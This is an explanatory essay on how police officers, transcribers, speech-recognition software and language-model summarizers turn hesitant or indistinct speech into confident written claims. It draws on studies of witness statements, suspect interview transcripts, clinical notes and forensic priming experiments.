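# How Summarizers Turn Ambiguous Speech into Confident Claims in High-Stakes Records

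## How a record comes to say more than the speaker did

Police files, medical notes and social workers' case records all contain written accounts of what people said. A language model, software that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, can now draft these accounts from a recording or transcript. Spoken answers are full of hesitations, self-corrections and half-heard words, and the written version usually leaves most of them out. Certainty inflation occurs when a written record states a claim more firmly than the speaker or the audio supports. Human record-writers did this long before language models existed. Linguists, speech engineers and medical researchers have each studied part of how it happens.

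The following example is constructed and does not come from a real case. Two police officers are asking a witness about a missing car. She answers:

> "I think Danny took the, no, he was going to take the keys. Lee was there as well. And then he [one word inaudible] the car, about ten, maybe."

Over her last three words one officer asks "So he drove off?", and somewhere in the overlap there is a "yeah". It could be the witness or it could be the other officer. A summarizer reduces all this to one sentence:

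> "Danny took the keys and drove off in the car at 10 p.m."

The sentence is fluent, and a busy reader would find nothing in it to query.

### Four kinds of uncertainty

The witness begins with "I think" and ends with "maybe". Both are hedges, words or phrases that weaken a speaker's commitment to a claim, and they express the speaker's own doubt. Some hedges are easier to miss. *An Annotation Scheme for Factuality and its Application to Parliamentary Proceedings* (2025), a scheme for marking how firmly politicians commit themselves, counts "approximately", "sometimes" and the "up to" in a grant of up to a certain sum. By that standard "about ten, maybe" has two hedges in it and "at 10 p.m." has none. (It is also unclear how far the "I think" reaches. She attaches it to a clause that she then abandons, and she may or may not be surer of the corrected version.)

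The witness may have been certain of what she was saying when she spoke the inaudible word, but the listener can't be sure what it was. This is hearing uncertainty, which is doubt about which words someone said or who said them. The example has both kinds. A verb is missing, where "moved", "locked", "left" and "took" would all fit, and it is unclear who said "yeah". The summary's "drove off" comes from the officer's question, and the witness never audibly says those words.

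Even a perfect recording would not settle who "he" is in "and then he", because she has been talking about Danny but named Lee last. This is ambiguity of meaning or reference, where the words are clear but fit more than one reading. A typist can also create this ambiguity. Haworth and colleagues (2023), in *For the Record*, compared recordings of police interviews with the official transcripts in one force in England and Wales. One transcript had "he met someone knew", which could mean someone he knew or someone new, and nobody could tell which from the page.

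A summary can also change an event's status, which is whether it was done, planned, offered, asked about or taken back. The witness starts to say that Danny took something, then retracts that and describes a plan instead. The summarizer kept "took," a word she used only in the statement she retracted. Medical writing has a close parallel. *Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) sorts the doubt in clinical documents into levels, one of which is for conditions that a doctor mentions only as something to check for or rule out. "Rule out pneumonia" makes no claim, even a weak one, about whether the patient has pneumonia.

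It is useful to keep the four apart because they have different remedies. One more question from the officer would probably have clarified the pronoun and the point about the keys. Replaying the audio on better headphones might recover the verb, but neither step would make the witness surer about the time.

### What inflation is, and what it is easily confused with

A proposition is a single claim that can be true or false, however firmly someone states it. "I think Danny took the keys", "Danny definitely took the keys" and "Did Danny take the keys?" share the proposition that Danny took the keys. Du and his co-authors base their method on this distinction, pairing each medical condition ("pneumonia") with the cue that qualifies it ("possible"). If a summarizer deletes the cue, the sentence is still grammatical and on the same topic, but a clinician may go straight to treatment when a possible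 pneumonia might have called for another scan.

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a real radiology report that noted extra space behind a patient's breastbone and offered chronic obstructive pulmonary disease as one possible explanation among others. A small language model, asked only to paraphrase the report, attributed the space to the disease. Belem and colleagues call a change in expressed certainty "certainty distortion", whether it raises certainty (inflation) or lowers it, and measure it as the share of rewrites in which it occurs.

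Making an ambiguous statement definite is different from inventing or omitting a detail. If the summary had said the car was silver, it would have invented a detail with no source. In the example, omission is partly responsible for the false certainty, because the summarizer dropped Lee and left Danny as the only person "he" could refer to. Du and colleagues count omissions separately, so that a condition missing from a summary is not confused with one that the summary keeps but states as definite.

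Inflation also doesn't show how confident the model was. A model can assign a low probability to its own wording and still produce a flat assertion, because the sentence need not reflect that number. Du and colleagues state that they measure only whether the doubt in the source survives, not the model's internal confidence. Belem and colleagues likewise separate expressed certainty from calibration (whether a model's probabilities match how often it turns out to be right) and from truth. People tend to resist the separation from truth. If Danny really did take the keys and drive away at ten that night, the summary would be correct but still inflated, because it attributes to the witness an account she did not give. A court that treated the summary as her testimony would be relying on evidence it doesn't have.

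In research on summarization, faithfulness is the degree to which everything in a summary has support in its source. Whether it covers all of this depends on what counts as support. Danny, the keys, the car and the number ten are all on the recording, so a comparison of topics would pass the summary. Du and colleagues found a similar problem when they scored their models' output with BERTScore, an automatic measure of how similar two texts are. The scores were around 82% in every condition, even when a stricter prompt had led the models to preserve much more of the original uncertainty, which suggests that the measure is hardly sensitive to the difference.

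Checklists do better if they include certainty. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), a paper on checklists for automatic graders, includes one that accepts a claim if the conversation contains it or can reasonably be read that way. A separate item covers suggestions, tentative plans and questions that have turned into decisions or facts. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) has six questions on certainty, including whether a summary leaves out words like "may" and whether it presents speculation as established fact. For the same reason, Belem and colleagues want "epistemic faithfulness", meaning faithfulness to how certain the source was, to be evaluated separately.

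The allowance for reasonable readings is somewhat suspect here. Given the keys, the car and a "yeah", "drove off" is a fairly reasonable reading, and it is acceptable in the notes of a team meeting. But a witness statement in a theft case is supposed to let someone else decide which reading is reasonable, and they can't do that if the summarizer has already decided.

### From the recording to the reader

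Haworth's *Tapes, transcripts and trials* (2018) contrasts police interviews with physical evidence. Investigators preserve physical evidence under strict rules, but an interview changes considerably between the interview room and the courtroom, and the justice system largely overlooks these changes. Seven years later, Haworth told a House of Lords inquiry into police transcription that essentially nothing had changed (Public Services Committee, *Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2025). When a summarizer is used, the witness's answer passes through five forms: audio, transcript, summary, signed record, and the eventual reader's interpretation.

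Some of what the witness conveyed is lost before anyone types a word. If she nodded towards a photograph of Lee as she said "he", an audio recording doesn't capture the nod. One verb is also inaudible on the recording.

The next step is the transcript, which is often produced by automatic speech recognition (ASR), software that turns audio into text. In *Written evidence (POL0002)*, submitted to the same inquiry, Harrington explains that such systems work out the most probable sequence of words for a set of sounds, which makes them bad at handling speakers who stop halfway through a word. A speaker in her data said "He does a cooki- he does cooking now", and the software produced two neat sentences, the first about a cookie. She has also seen overlapping speech disappear completely from ASR transcripts when a human listener could easily follow it. The witness's answer has a repair and an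 overlap within a few seconds. If the software misses her "no", the retraction becomes hard to see. If it misses the overlap but keeps the "yeah", she appears to be confirming something.

Recognisers also tidy. They learn from clean text and tend to produce clean text, without the fillers and restarts. According to *Affective Marker Fusion with ASR-Erased Time for Behavioural Ambivalence and Hesitancy Recognition* (2026), only 7% of the transcripts that the recogniser Whisper made for one dataset contained any filler word at all, and this was a dataset for studying hesitancy. (The gaps were still there in the timestamps.)

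How much harm tidying does depends on the material. In *ASR-Style Transcript Normalization Removes Useful Pragmatic Signal for Dialogue Act Classification*, Onyekwelu-Udoka and Islam (2026) trained classifiers to label the function of each utterance in a conversation, such as acknowledging, answering or holding the floor. Heavy cleaning lowered the scores of all five neural models on all three datasets. Removing only the fillers and the listener's "uh-huh" and "mhm" hurt performance on meetings and call-centre dialogues, but had mixed effects on telephone conversations. The study tested classifiers, not human readers, but their task is close to working out what the stray "yeah" meant, since a listener's "yeah" may mean no more than "go on".

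Removing hesitations from a transcript can change how people read it. In *The Role of Disfluencies in Speech Translation*, Züfle, Teleki and colleagues (2026) had 18 raters judge the emotions in 80 clips of telephone speech, some from the audio, some from a transcript that kept the hesitations, and some from a cleaned transcript. On average, 67% of raters agreed on the overall tone of a cleaned transcript, against about 61% for each of the other two versions. The cleaned text looked clearer, but cleaning had also removed some of what the raters had disagreed about. Züfle and colleagues also suggest that removing hesitations can make speakers sound more confident than they were. This is plausible, but their experiment on emotion did not test it.

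Then a language model summarizes the transcript. It reads the text as tokens (words and pieces of words), computes a probability for each token that might come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the summary is complete. Training shaped those probabilities, first on huge quantities of existing text and later on examples and human ratings of good answers. Nothing in this procedure requires the summary to keep a speaker's doubt about a claim. "I think" adds a couple of tokens, so a model instructed to be brief can easily drop it.

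It is less clear why models lean towards certainty rather than err at random. Belem and colleagues suggest that models may pick up the habits of a genre, as science journalism tends to drop hedges and radiology tends to keep them, or that later training may favour text that sounds decisive. They have not established either as the cause. The hedges of ordinary talk, which people use when giving statements to the police, may be especially likely to be lost. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) compared transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos with summaries of them and found that most conversational hedges had disappeared, while formal ones had increased slightly.

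Human summarizers face the same choices. The transcribers Haworth and colleagues studied had no training in summarizing, yet they summarized long stretches of interview and decided for themselves what mattered as evidence. They also had to choose a reporting verb, and "claimed" and "insisted" leave a different impression from "said". In one interview, a suspect with no memory of the act said that if there was enough evidence he would put his hands up and say he'd done it. The transcriber kept every word but put "yeah I've done it" on a new line in its own box, with a time beside it, which made the conditional statement look more like a confession.

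Somebody then signs the record. The signature should mean that a person has compared it with the recording, and sometimes it does. A Greater Manchester superintendent told the Public Services Committee at a later session that the officer in the case has to check the transcript and provide a statement confirming it. Haworth had described a force where the typists signed for accuracy and sent the transcript on with a note reading "Please check". The officers took the signature to mean that they should no longer change the document, and quite possibly nobody checked it. Checking is also hard, because reading a transcript primes people to hear what it contains. Harrington and her colleagues asked people to correct an ASR transcript in which "But yeah, no" had become "Yeah I know", which turned a denial into an acknowledgement. Only 40% of them fixed it. Clinicians who use an AI scribe, a product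 that listens to a consultation and drafts the official note, have much the same job.

Finally, readers mostly rely on the written record and don't go back to the recording. The law in England and Wales encourages this because, as *For the Record* points out, case law and legislation treat tapes, transcripts and summaries as interchangeable. In court, the prosecution commonly reads the suspect's interview aloud from the transcript, with a lawyer and a police officer taking the parts. The police witnesses said recordings weren't played because court time is short, interviews can run to hours or days, and editing audio used to be very difficult. A barrister estimated that playing one murder suspect's interviews in full would take three or four days. Haworth, who once practised at the Bar, recalled being handed a file half an hour before a trial that was a fifteen-minute walk away, which left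 too little time to listen to the 45-minute interview.

Other barristers told the Public Services Committee that this picture is too bleak. They said Crown Court counsel listen to the recordings, working through the night if necessary, and never rely on summaries, which one of them called unreliable. They had also found no case in which the Court of Appeal had to consider a miscarriage of justice caused by poor recording or transcription. Their account of their own practice is credible, but counsel in a murder trial have stronger reasons to check than almost anyone else who handles these documents. Fiona Rutherford, who runs the law reform charity Justice, pointed to the magistrates' courts, where a prosecutor may have fifteen cases in the list and could not check that thoroughly even by working every available minute. A doctor coming on shift or a social worker taking over a family's file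 is probably closer to that prosecutor's position, and often has no recording to check.

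## Police statements and interview records compared with the recordings

Police in England and Wales have to record their interviews with suspects, but not with most witnesses. An officer questions the witness, writes a first-person statement as the witness, and asks the witness to sign it. Usually there is no recording, so nobody can check the statement against the conversation. A few researchers have found or arranged interviews where they could make this comparison. Their results are the baseline for judging a language model that would draft statements in an officer's place, since officers already do this work imperfectly.

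### What officers write down

In *From Verbal Account to Written Evidence* (2022), Milne, Nunan and colleagues compared 15 real interviews with the resulting signed statements. The interviews date from a 2001 evaluation of police interview training, for which officers taped themselves interviewing witnesses and victims and then writing up the statements. Ten cases involved theft, three criminal damage, one assault and one a public order incident. The statements averaged under three handwritten pages.

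A coder went through each pair and sorted the details into five categories:

- Consistent: the witness mentioned the detail and the officer wrote it down.
- Omission: the witness mentioned it and the officer left it out ("Car was definitely a Metro").
- Distortion: the officer wrote it down wrongly ("Few of the lads" became "Gang of youths").
- Contradiction: the statement directly conflicts with the witness's words ("Couldn't hear what was being said" became "I recall the conversation during this").
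- Intrusion: the witness never mentioned it, but it is in the statement ("Brown hair").

A separate label covered facts the officer already knew, such as the witness's address, so that these didn't count as errors.

All 15 statements had errors. Officers had added details in 13 of them and contradicted the witness in three. The share of details consistent with the interview ranged from 19% to 87% per statement. Of the 3,572 details across all 15 pairs, 66% were consistent, 15% omitted, 7% added and 6% distorted. Most of the rest were already known to the officer, and ten were contradictions. One statement contained 105 details that the witness had not given, compared with 147 in the other 14 combined.

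The examples show changes in certainty better than the totals do. The written statement makes the witness who couldn't hear the conversation appear able to testify about it. In another case the witness said "I didn't actually see any damage", and the officer left that out. Milne and colleagues count this as an omission like any other, but it removed a limit on what the witness claimed to know.

One of the added sentences was "There were no obstructions to my view", which makes everything else in the statement look more reliable. It may well have come from a checklist. Walsh, Areh and colleagues (2022), in *When law enforcement interview witnesses and write their statements*, describe an eight-point list, based on a court ruling, that officers learn to use with eyewitnesses. The points include obstructions, distance, visibility and the time since the incident. Of the 30 investigators they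 watched at work, 19 asked about only two of the eight. An officer who knows that a good statement covers obstructions, but forgot to ask about them, could easily be tempted to add the sentence anyway.

Not all of the changes made witnesses sound more certain. Leaving out "definitely a Metro" made the witness sound less sure about the car than they were. When a witness said that "one of them" was carrying a television, the officer wrote "They were carrying TV", which is no more certain than the original but implicates more people.

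*Police witness interviews 'were flawed'* (Bennetto, 1994) reports an earlier study with much the same results. Inspector Maxwell McLean of West Yorkshire Police compared tapes of 16 witness interviews from 1992 with the officers' written statements. Every witness had signed the statement as a true record, but every statement left out relevant information, with 14 items missing on average and 38 in the worst case. Four times, across three interviews, officers wrote down the opposite of what the witness was telling them. McLean thought they did this to keep the account plausible.

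McLean also remarked that an answer, "however uncertainly and haltingly" the witness gives it, "becomes a 'fact'". He was describing pressure on the witness as well as note-taking. He said that people feel they ought to know the answer because an officer has asked the question, and that "the witness leaves all doubt behind", especially if the interviewer seems pleased. By his count, 65% of the officers' questions were leading or otherwise likely to produce a distorted answer.

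A witness's answers can become more confident during an interview, which complicates any comparison between the statement and the recording. She may guess at something early on and state it as fact ten minutes later, after the officer has repeated it back to her approvingly. An officer who writes down the later version is reporting her latest words correctly, so a coder will find the change only by going back to her first, hesitant answer. A language model working from a complete transcript would have both answers, but nothing in particular would lead it to favor the first.

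### Notes and memory

Some of the loss is ordinary forgetting. Interviewers have to listen, plan the next question and take notes at the same time, and people remember the gist of a conversation better than its wording. Hedges are mostly wording. Milne and colleagues summarize four earlier studies that measured how much survives:

| Study | What the researchers examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Köhnken and colleagues, 1994 | Statements that interviewers wrote immediately after talking to mock witnesses | About two thirds of the witness's information survived |
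| Lamb and colleagues, 2000 | "Verbatim" notes of 20 real interviews with child witnesses or victims | 25% of the forensically relevant details were missing |
| Hyman Gregory and colleagues, 2011 | Notes and later reports by 13 US police investigators on one mock interview | 68% of the witness's information was missing, and 40% of that was relevant to the crime |
| Malsch and colleagues, 2018 | Written reports of interviews with suspects | The reports accounted for 24% of the words spoken, including the interviewer's |

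Ranking these omission rates would be a mistake, because one team counted words, another counted relevant details, and the other two counted all the information. A high omission rate also doesn't mean that a record is overconfident, since a short statement that keeps "I think" may be more faithful to the witness's doubt than a long one that drops it.

Walsh and colleagues separated the witness's errors from the investigator's. Thirty people, most of them support staff at a small UK law enforcement agency, each watched a video of a crime lasting about two and a half minutes. Within two hours, an investigator from the agency interviewed each person on camera and wrote their statement. The researchers compared each interview with the video, and then each statement with the interview.

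The witnesses' interview accounts were 88% accurate on average. The written statements reflected those accounts with 87% accuracy, ranging from 52% to 100%, and only one of the 30 matched its interview completely. Across both steps, accuracy fell to 77%. Writing the statements therefore introduced roughly as much error as the witnesses' own memories, although omissions counted as errors only when the statements were compared with the interviews.

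The conditions were fairly favourable. The incidents were short, the witnesses were mostly colleagues, and the investigators had attended a refresher course on interviewing the week before. Twenty of the investigators had at least ten years' experience, but experience was unrelated to the accuracy of the statement. Better interviewers did produce more accurate statements, with a combined accuracy of 82% for those whose technique was at least satisfactory, compared with 65% for the rest. The human baseline therefore depends a good deal on the investigator's interviewing skill, and a vendor could make a drafting system look good by comparing it with a weak interviewer.

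### When the questions disappear

A witness statement also changes the form of the conversation. Haworth cites research from Sweden (Jönsson and Linell), the Netherlands (Komter) and Australia on police records that turn questions and answers into a continuous narrative, in the first or third person. The police officer writes the narrative, but it reads as the interviewee's own. Witness statements in England and Wales work this way too. Drawing on Rock's 2001 study of how such a statement is produced, Walsh and colleagues say that the officer and the witness can construct it together.

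Readers of the finished document can't see this. The law does not require officers to include their questions. Milne and colleagues quote two barristers, Heaton-Armstrong and Wolchover, who complained in 1992 that officers were reluctant to admit that "the narrative was obtained by questioning" and let people believe the witness had dictated it.

Leaving the questions out of a statement can remove doubt even if the officer copies every answer exactly. Suppose an officer asks "Roughly how tall was he?" and the witness answers "Six foot." If the officer writes "He was six foot tall," the statement keeps the witness's words but loses the "roughly" from the question.

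Suppose an officer asks a witness whether the man had a beard, and she says she doesn't know. The officer asks whether he might have had a bit of stubble, and she says "Yeah, could have." If the written statement reads "He had stubble", it omits her "could have", which an attentive note-taker might have kept. It also omits that the officer introduced the word "stubble" and that her first answer was "don't know". Adding a hedge to the sentence would not restore either of those facts.

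The narrative form survives partly because it is easier to use. Walsh and colleagues acknowledge that an account in logical order is much easier to use than a recording in which the witness remembers things in random order. Milne and colleagues note that lawyers often criticize video interviews for rambling and not being chronological. They also suspect that some of the distortions arise because officers try to write what the justice system regards as a "good" statement.

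### What a signature is worth

In the two studies of real interviews, all 31 witnesses read and signed their statements, which is the obvious safeguard against mistakes, but every statement still had errors or gaps. In the experiment by Walsh and colleagues, investigators had to get the witness's agreement to what they had written, and no witness contested an inaccuracy.

Milne and colleagues cite *Witnesses' failure to detect covert manipulations in their written statements* (Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach, 2017) as evidence that witnesses don't notice alterations or errors in their own statements. If witnesses can miss changes that someone has covertly made, they are unlikely to notice a missing "I think".

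Some witnesses probably miss errors, and others probably notice them but stay quiet. Walsh and colleagues suggest that witnesses may be tired by the end of the interview, may defer to the police, or may trust that the officer got it right. Displaying the changes more clearly would help witnesses who miss errors, but it would do less for those who see a mistake and don't want to argue.

The signed statement can then affect the witness's testimony. Cases take a long time to reach court, and witnesses often reread their statements before testifying. Milne and colleagues warn that this rereading may alter the memory itself. If a witness is still unsure at trial, lawyers can use the difference between her statement and her live testimony to discredit her. Someone who told the officer "I think it was Danny", signed "It was Danny" and says "I think" again in the witness box will appear to be backing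 down.

### Suspect interviews on the way to court

Suspects are in a better position because their interviews are recorded. Before the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, officers wrote up these interviews afterwards from notes and memory, and several miscarriages of justice involved records that police had corrupted or invented. Compulsory recording dealt with that problem, but Haworth identifies four points where the evidence can still change: what the transcriber can hear, how speech is turned into text, what gets cut, and how the result reaches the court.

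Official transcripts seldom mark a passage as unclear. A transcriber who isn't sure will generally make an informed guess, and readers can't tell the guess from the rest of the transcript. Haworth repeats a case in which a police transcriber heard "German" as "hallucinogenic" on a covert recording of a man later accused of making ecstasy.

Transcribers also decide how to record silence. Haworth met a group of them in one force and asked what they typed when a suspect didn't answer. One used "no audible reply", while another used "defendant remained silent" or "defendant refuses to reply". "No audible reply" leaves open the possibility that the suspect nodded or muttered something, while "refuses to reply" presents a gap on the tape as a deliberate refusal. (Haworth concedes that "no audible reply" could also create an ambiguity where there was none.) The wording matters legally because, since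 1994, courts in England and Wales have been able to draw inferences when defendants rely on a fact that they didn't mention under questioning. As Haworth pointed out to the Public Services Committee, a suspect may seem not to have mentioned something that a transcriber left out when summarizing.

Editing makes larger changes. In one case of suspected affray, the official record included a transcript of about seven minutes of a 15-minute interview. In the omitted part, the man protested that the police had already come to his home, that he had told them to go and shut the door after them, and that he hadn't been causing trouble. He asked why they hadn't left him alone, and the interviewer replied that it was because of the nature of his ex-wife's phone call. The record reduced this exchange to one sentence, which stated that officers attended because of the call and "their subsequent concern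 for him".

Nobody in that exchange mentioned concern. The claim of concern is a circumstantial inference, a plausible conclusion that a summarizer draws from a conversation and states as if somebody had said it. It also favours the police. The omission helped the man in one way, by removing his own account of swearing at the officers, but it also removed his objection to their justification, which stayed in.

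Haworth gives reasons to expect a slant in the transcribers' work, though she doesn't accuse them of bad faith and they told her how much they cared about balance. Of the nine times they referred to interviewees by a noun, they said "defendant" seven times and "offender" once, although the point of an interview is to find out whether the person should become either. Their guidance on what to keep was a folder of "points to prove" for common offences, taken from material for prosecutors, with no matching list of defences such as self-defence or duress. A model given the same folder as its instructions would presumably produce the same slant.

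*For the Record*, the later study of one police force, is more reassuring about the passages that transcribers typed in full. Across 25 suspect interviews and four witness interviews, Haworth and her colleagues found no widespread problem with the accuracy of the words themselves. They found at least two errors that affected important evidence, but most of their other concerns were about summaries, layout and inconsistency.

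This inconsistency particularly affects how transcribers mark speech they can't hear clearly. Some typed "inaudible", some "unintelligible" and some a row of dots. Dots could also mean a silence, an unfinished word, overlapping speech, or a switch between summary and full transcription. Police interviewers interpreted the dots in different ways, and one had to ask the transcriber what they meant. Readers may therefore miss a transcriber's doubt even when it is recorded.

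Interviewers in the force had such a low opinion of the transcripts that they tended not to use them in investigations. Some relied instead on their notes and memory of the interview, which is uncomfortably close to how the police worked before 1984.

Practice varies between forces. In 2025 a detective sergeant told the Public Services Committee that the Metropolitan Police transcribes its suspect interviews verbatim, and a Greater Manchester superintendent said that his force mostly does. Verbatim transcription is slow. A typist in London can take a day to get through 30 minutes of audio, and both forces are worried about replacing typists who have been there for decades. This makes automatic drafting attractive to them, whether or not it handles doubt well.

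### Reading the transcript aloud

Reading a transcript aloud in court gives the words a new tone of voice. Lord Blencathra, who introduced the rules on twin-deck tape recorders as a Home Office minister in the 1990s, told the committee that everyone had assumed courts would play the tapes. Apart from the practical obstacles that police witnesses described, the only reasons Haworth has found why courts don't are habit and the principle that evidence should be oral.

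Her best example comes from the trial of Harold Shipman, a family doctor accused of murdering 15 patients. In his police interview, Shipman had said of a will, "I've no knowledge of it but...", and the interviewer had asked him to explain the "but". At the trial, the police witness reading the interviewer's part left the "but" out of the quotation, then asked for an explanation of it. The prosecutor had to stop him and have him reread it.

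That word suggested that Shipman's denial might not be complete. The court noticed it was missing only because the next sentence made no sense without it. If the reader had skipped an "I think" or a "maybe" instead, the passage would have sounded normal.

Police witnesses, like the linguists, had little enthusiasm for the practice. The detective sergeant called it "somewhat perverse and perhaps bizarre" that the prosecution side reads the suspect's words, often with an officer who wasn't at the interview, and saw a risk of too much or too little emphasis. Richard Kempshall, a detective inspector, said the transcripts had multiple errors in a trial he had been in the week before. He has had good results from using a full transcript and selected clips, which can reduce a four-hour interview to ten minutes of key evidence.

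The Greater Manchester superintendent, Mark Kenny, defended the existing safeguards. He said that prosecution and defence agree on the text before anyone reads it out, that either side can ask for the recording, and that he expected the judge or the defence to step in if someone read the text unfairly. Haworth agreed that they could step in but knew of no case where they had. Kenny also made the fair point that a frightened or angry suspect may come across far worse on video than on paper, so playing the recording restores the hesitations but may also prejudice the jury.

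Nobody knows how often any of this changes a verdict. Helen Fraser, who studies forensic transcription at the University of Melbourne, told the committee that her group had tried several times to count cases and found it extremely difficult because no database identifies them.

### What nobody has counted

The two sets of real witness statements are small and old. One has 16 interviews from a single force in 1992 and the other has 15 from two forces around 2001, mostly about minor crime. The officers knew they were being recorded, which may have made them more careful than usual. Milne and colleagues argue that the results still apply because the way police produce witness statements has hardly changed since. That is believable for England and Wales, where Walsh and colleagues also describe handwritten statements as the norm, but the argument is only about procedure, and nobody has repeated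 the measurement on recent cases. Haworth's examples are more recent and more closely analysed, but she chose them to show what can go wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

More seriously, none of the coding schemes has a category for certainty. Suppose a witness says "It was a Metro, I think" and the officer writes "The car was a Metro." Milne and colleagues' coder could reasonably have marked the car as consistent, or marked a distortion. Walsh and colleagues would apparently have scored it as accurate, since the make of car matches. In the first study, a second coder checked four of the 15 pairs and agreed with the first 99.3% of the time. That is very high for a task that includes deciding whether "gang" distorts "few of the lads", but it doesn't show that the coding caught lost hedges if neither coder was looking for them.

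As a result, there is no figure for how often police officers inflate certainty. The 66% of details that Milne and colleagues found to be consistent could include many inflated claims or almost none. Neither a company that says its software preserves a witness's doubt better than officers do, nor a critic who says the opposite, has a rate for officers to compare it with. The 15 pairs could still provide a first estimate if someone rechecked the 2,365 consistent details and marked whether the officer had kept the witness's expressions of doubt, such as "I think".

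## Transcribing unclear and overlapping speech, by people and by machines

Milne and colleagues could compare officers' statements with the tapes because their coder could hear what the witnesses said. But in many police recordings the speech is indistinct, meaning that noise, distance, overlap or poor recording keeps listeners from making out the words reliably. Any transcript of indistinct speech is partly an interpretation, whether a person or a program produces it.

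Listeners combine the sounds they hear with what they know about the situation, and Harrington explains that they rely more on that knowledge when the sounds are unclear. She gives an example from Richard Rhodes, a forensic speech expert who made an independent transcript of a police recording. The speakers were discussing how much they could lift at the gym, but police thought they were discussing weights of drugs.

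### Hearing what someone has suggested

In 1994 David Bain, a young New Zealander, phoned emergency services to say he had found his family murdered. A jury convicted him, but he later won a retrial. While digitising the call for the retrial, a police officer thought he heard "I shot the prick" in four seconds of heavy breathing that nobody had remarked on before. Phonetics experts on both sides agreed that the officer had misheard. The retrial jury never heard those four seconds, and it acquitted Bain.

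Fraser, Stevenson and Marks (2011), in *Interpretation of a Crisis Call*, used the recording to explore how the officer's version might have affected jurors if they had seen it. Almost none of the 190 participants heard the phrase unprompted. Many heard it once they had read it, and kept hearing it after learning of evidence that the transcript was wrong. Psychologists use the term "priming" for this influence of a suggestion on perception. Reading the phrase also had a significant effect on participants' verdicts.

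In a later experiment, *Injustice Arising from the Unnoticed Power of Priming*, Fraser and Kinoshita (2021) tested whether offering people a better alternative protects them. They played 15 seconds of the call to 50 students, who could replay it as often as they liked. The students first listened without any suggestion about the unclear part. They were then told that some people hear a certain phrase there, and later that some people hear a different one. Half of them got "I shot the prick" followed by "I can't breathe", and the other half got the reverse order.

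Without a suggestion, nobody heard "I shot the prick", about a third heard "I can't breathe", and 19 heard no words. When "I shot the prick" was suggested, about half of each group accepted it, most of them with some confidence. This was true even of the group that had just been offered "I can't breathe", 84% of whom had accepted it. By the end, only six of the 50 still heard no words. Hearing the more plausible phrase first therefore did little to stop listeners from accepting the other, which is a concern for courts that give jurors two competing transcripts and trust them to pick the right one.

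However, the students were asked whether the speaker "might have said" the phrase, which is a rather leading question because a person can say yes without hearing the words. An earlier experiment partly answers this objection because people also had to type what they heard. Fraser (2018), in *‘Assisting’ listeners to hear words that aren’t there*, gave 76 native English speakers a minute of covert recording from an Australian murder trial. They transcribed it without help, tried to find a suggested phrase in it, and could then transcribe it again.

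The phrase suggested to 39 of the listeners was "At the start we made a pact", from a police transcript that had been crucial to the conviction. The other 37 were given "Adelaide bank account", which Fraser had made up because it vaguely fitted some of the syllables. On first listening, one person had written the full Adelaide phrase and nobody had written anything like the pact phrase. After the suggestion, all 37 located "Adelaide bank account" in the recording, and 25 of them said they definitely heard it. Of the 30 who transcribed the recording again, 24 typed the phrase in full. Only 11 of the 39 located the pact phrase where the police had put it, and seven of the 31 who transcribed the recording again typed it there.

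The suggestion also changed what people heard in a different part of the recording. Originally, 3% had written "bank" there. Among those who had seen the Adelaide phrase, 37% did, apparently because they now thought the conversation was about banking.

A suggested wording that roughly fits the sounds is much more persuasive than one that doesn't, and transcription software is built to produce wordings that fit. An officer checking a machine's draft is also in a worse position than Fraser's volunteers, because he probably hasn't heard the recording before reading the draft.

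### Eight professionals at the same table

Transcribers disagree even when they have no case in mind. During the pilot stage of a large collection of spoken British English, eight experienced professionals each transcribed the same smartphone recording, just over four minutes long, of five adults talking in a busy restaurant. All eight followed the same written conventions and knew how many speakers there were.

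The eight transcripts range from 656 to 883 words. Between them, they contain 170 speaking turns, and only five are identical in all eight. The longest of those five is "yeah it is". In 78 turns, no two transcribers wrote exactly the same thing.

They disagreed even more about who was talking. Their agreement was 0.41 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means complete agreement. Researchers usually want at least 0.67 before drawing even tentative conclusions. Four of the five speakers had similar north-eastern accents, and three of those four were women of about the same age.

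Overlapping speech made both problems worse. While one speaker was doubting that a bowl of chips could contain 796 calories, somebody said "yeah". Some transcribers left the "yeah" out. Others included it, which split the speaker's sentence in two, and could identify the voice only as a woman's. Four of the eight transcripts contain the remark "don't get too excited", and the rest have nothing in its place.

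Some differences in wording would matter a great deal in a criminal case. One transcriber wrote "that's what I said" where most of the others wrote "that's what I was thinking". One heard "can you see in this light?" where another heard "I can't see in this light".

These counts exaggerate the disagreement in one respect, because a turn counted as agreement only if it matched word for word. Any two transcripts still shared about 80% of their words on average. The counts also measure only disagreement, since nobody has a correct transcript to check the transcripts against. The conventions let transcribers put a question mark beside a speaker they were unsure of and tag unclear speech. But the counts can't show how often transcribers knew they were guessing, because the comparison treated "probably speaker 4" as "speaker 4" and an unclear turn as a missing one.

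### How software settles on one wording

Automatic speech recognition fills the same kind of gap by calculation. Harrington (2023), in *Incorporating automatic speech recognition methods into the transcription of police-suspect interviews*, describes a common design with two parts. Such a system works roughly as follows:

1. It cuts the audio into very short slices and measures the energy at different frequencies in each.
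2. An acoustic model, trained on speech, estimates how well the slices fit each possible string of words.
3. A language model, trained on large amounts of text, estimates how likely each string is to occur in ordinary language.
4. The system combines the two estimates and prints the string with the highest total.

This calculation uses invented numbers and assumes that the witness's inaudible verb in the missing car example was either "moved" or "took". The acoustic model gives "moved" 0.50 and "took" 0.40, so "moved" fits the sound slightly better. The language model gives "moved" 0.10 and "took" 0.13, because people more often talk about taking cars. Multiplying the scores gives 0.050 for "moved" and 0.052 for "took", a split of about 49% to 51%. The transcript reads "took the car", just as it would if the split were 1% to 99%.

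Newer systems such as OpenAI's Whisper combine the two models in one network. Its encoder converts the audio into numbers, and its decoder uses those numbers and the words it has already written to produce the transcript one token at a time. A language model writes a summary in much the same way, and both have the same weakness: when the input provides little information, the preceding words can largely determine the next one. Many systems also calculate a confidence score for each word, but ordinary transcripts don't include it.

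Transcribing the same audio several times can reveal some of the alternatives that a single transcript leaves out. Loakes (2024), in *Automatic speech recognition and the transcription of indistinct forensic audio*, tried eight systems on 44 seconds of a band rehearsal with four speakers, instruments and overlapping talk. One musician asked about "another big drum fill". Depending on the version of Whisper and the audio file format, Whisper either transcribed the phrase correctly or produced "What about now being comfortable?" or "What about not being comfortable with my weight?"

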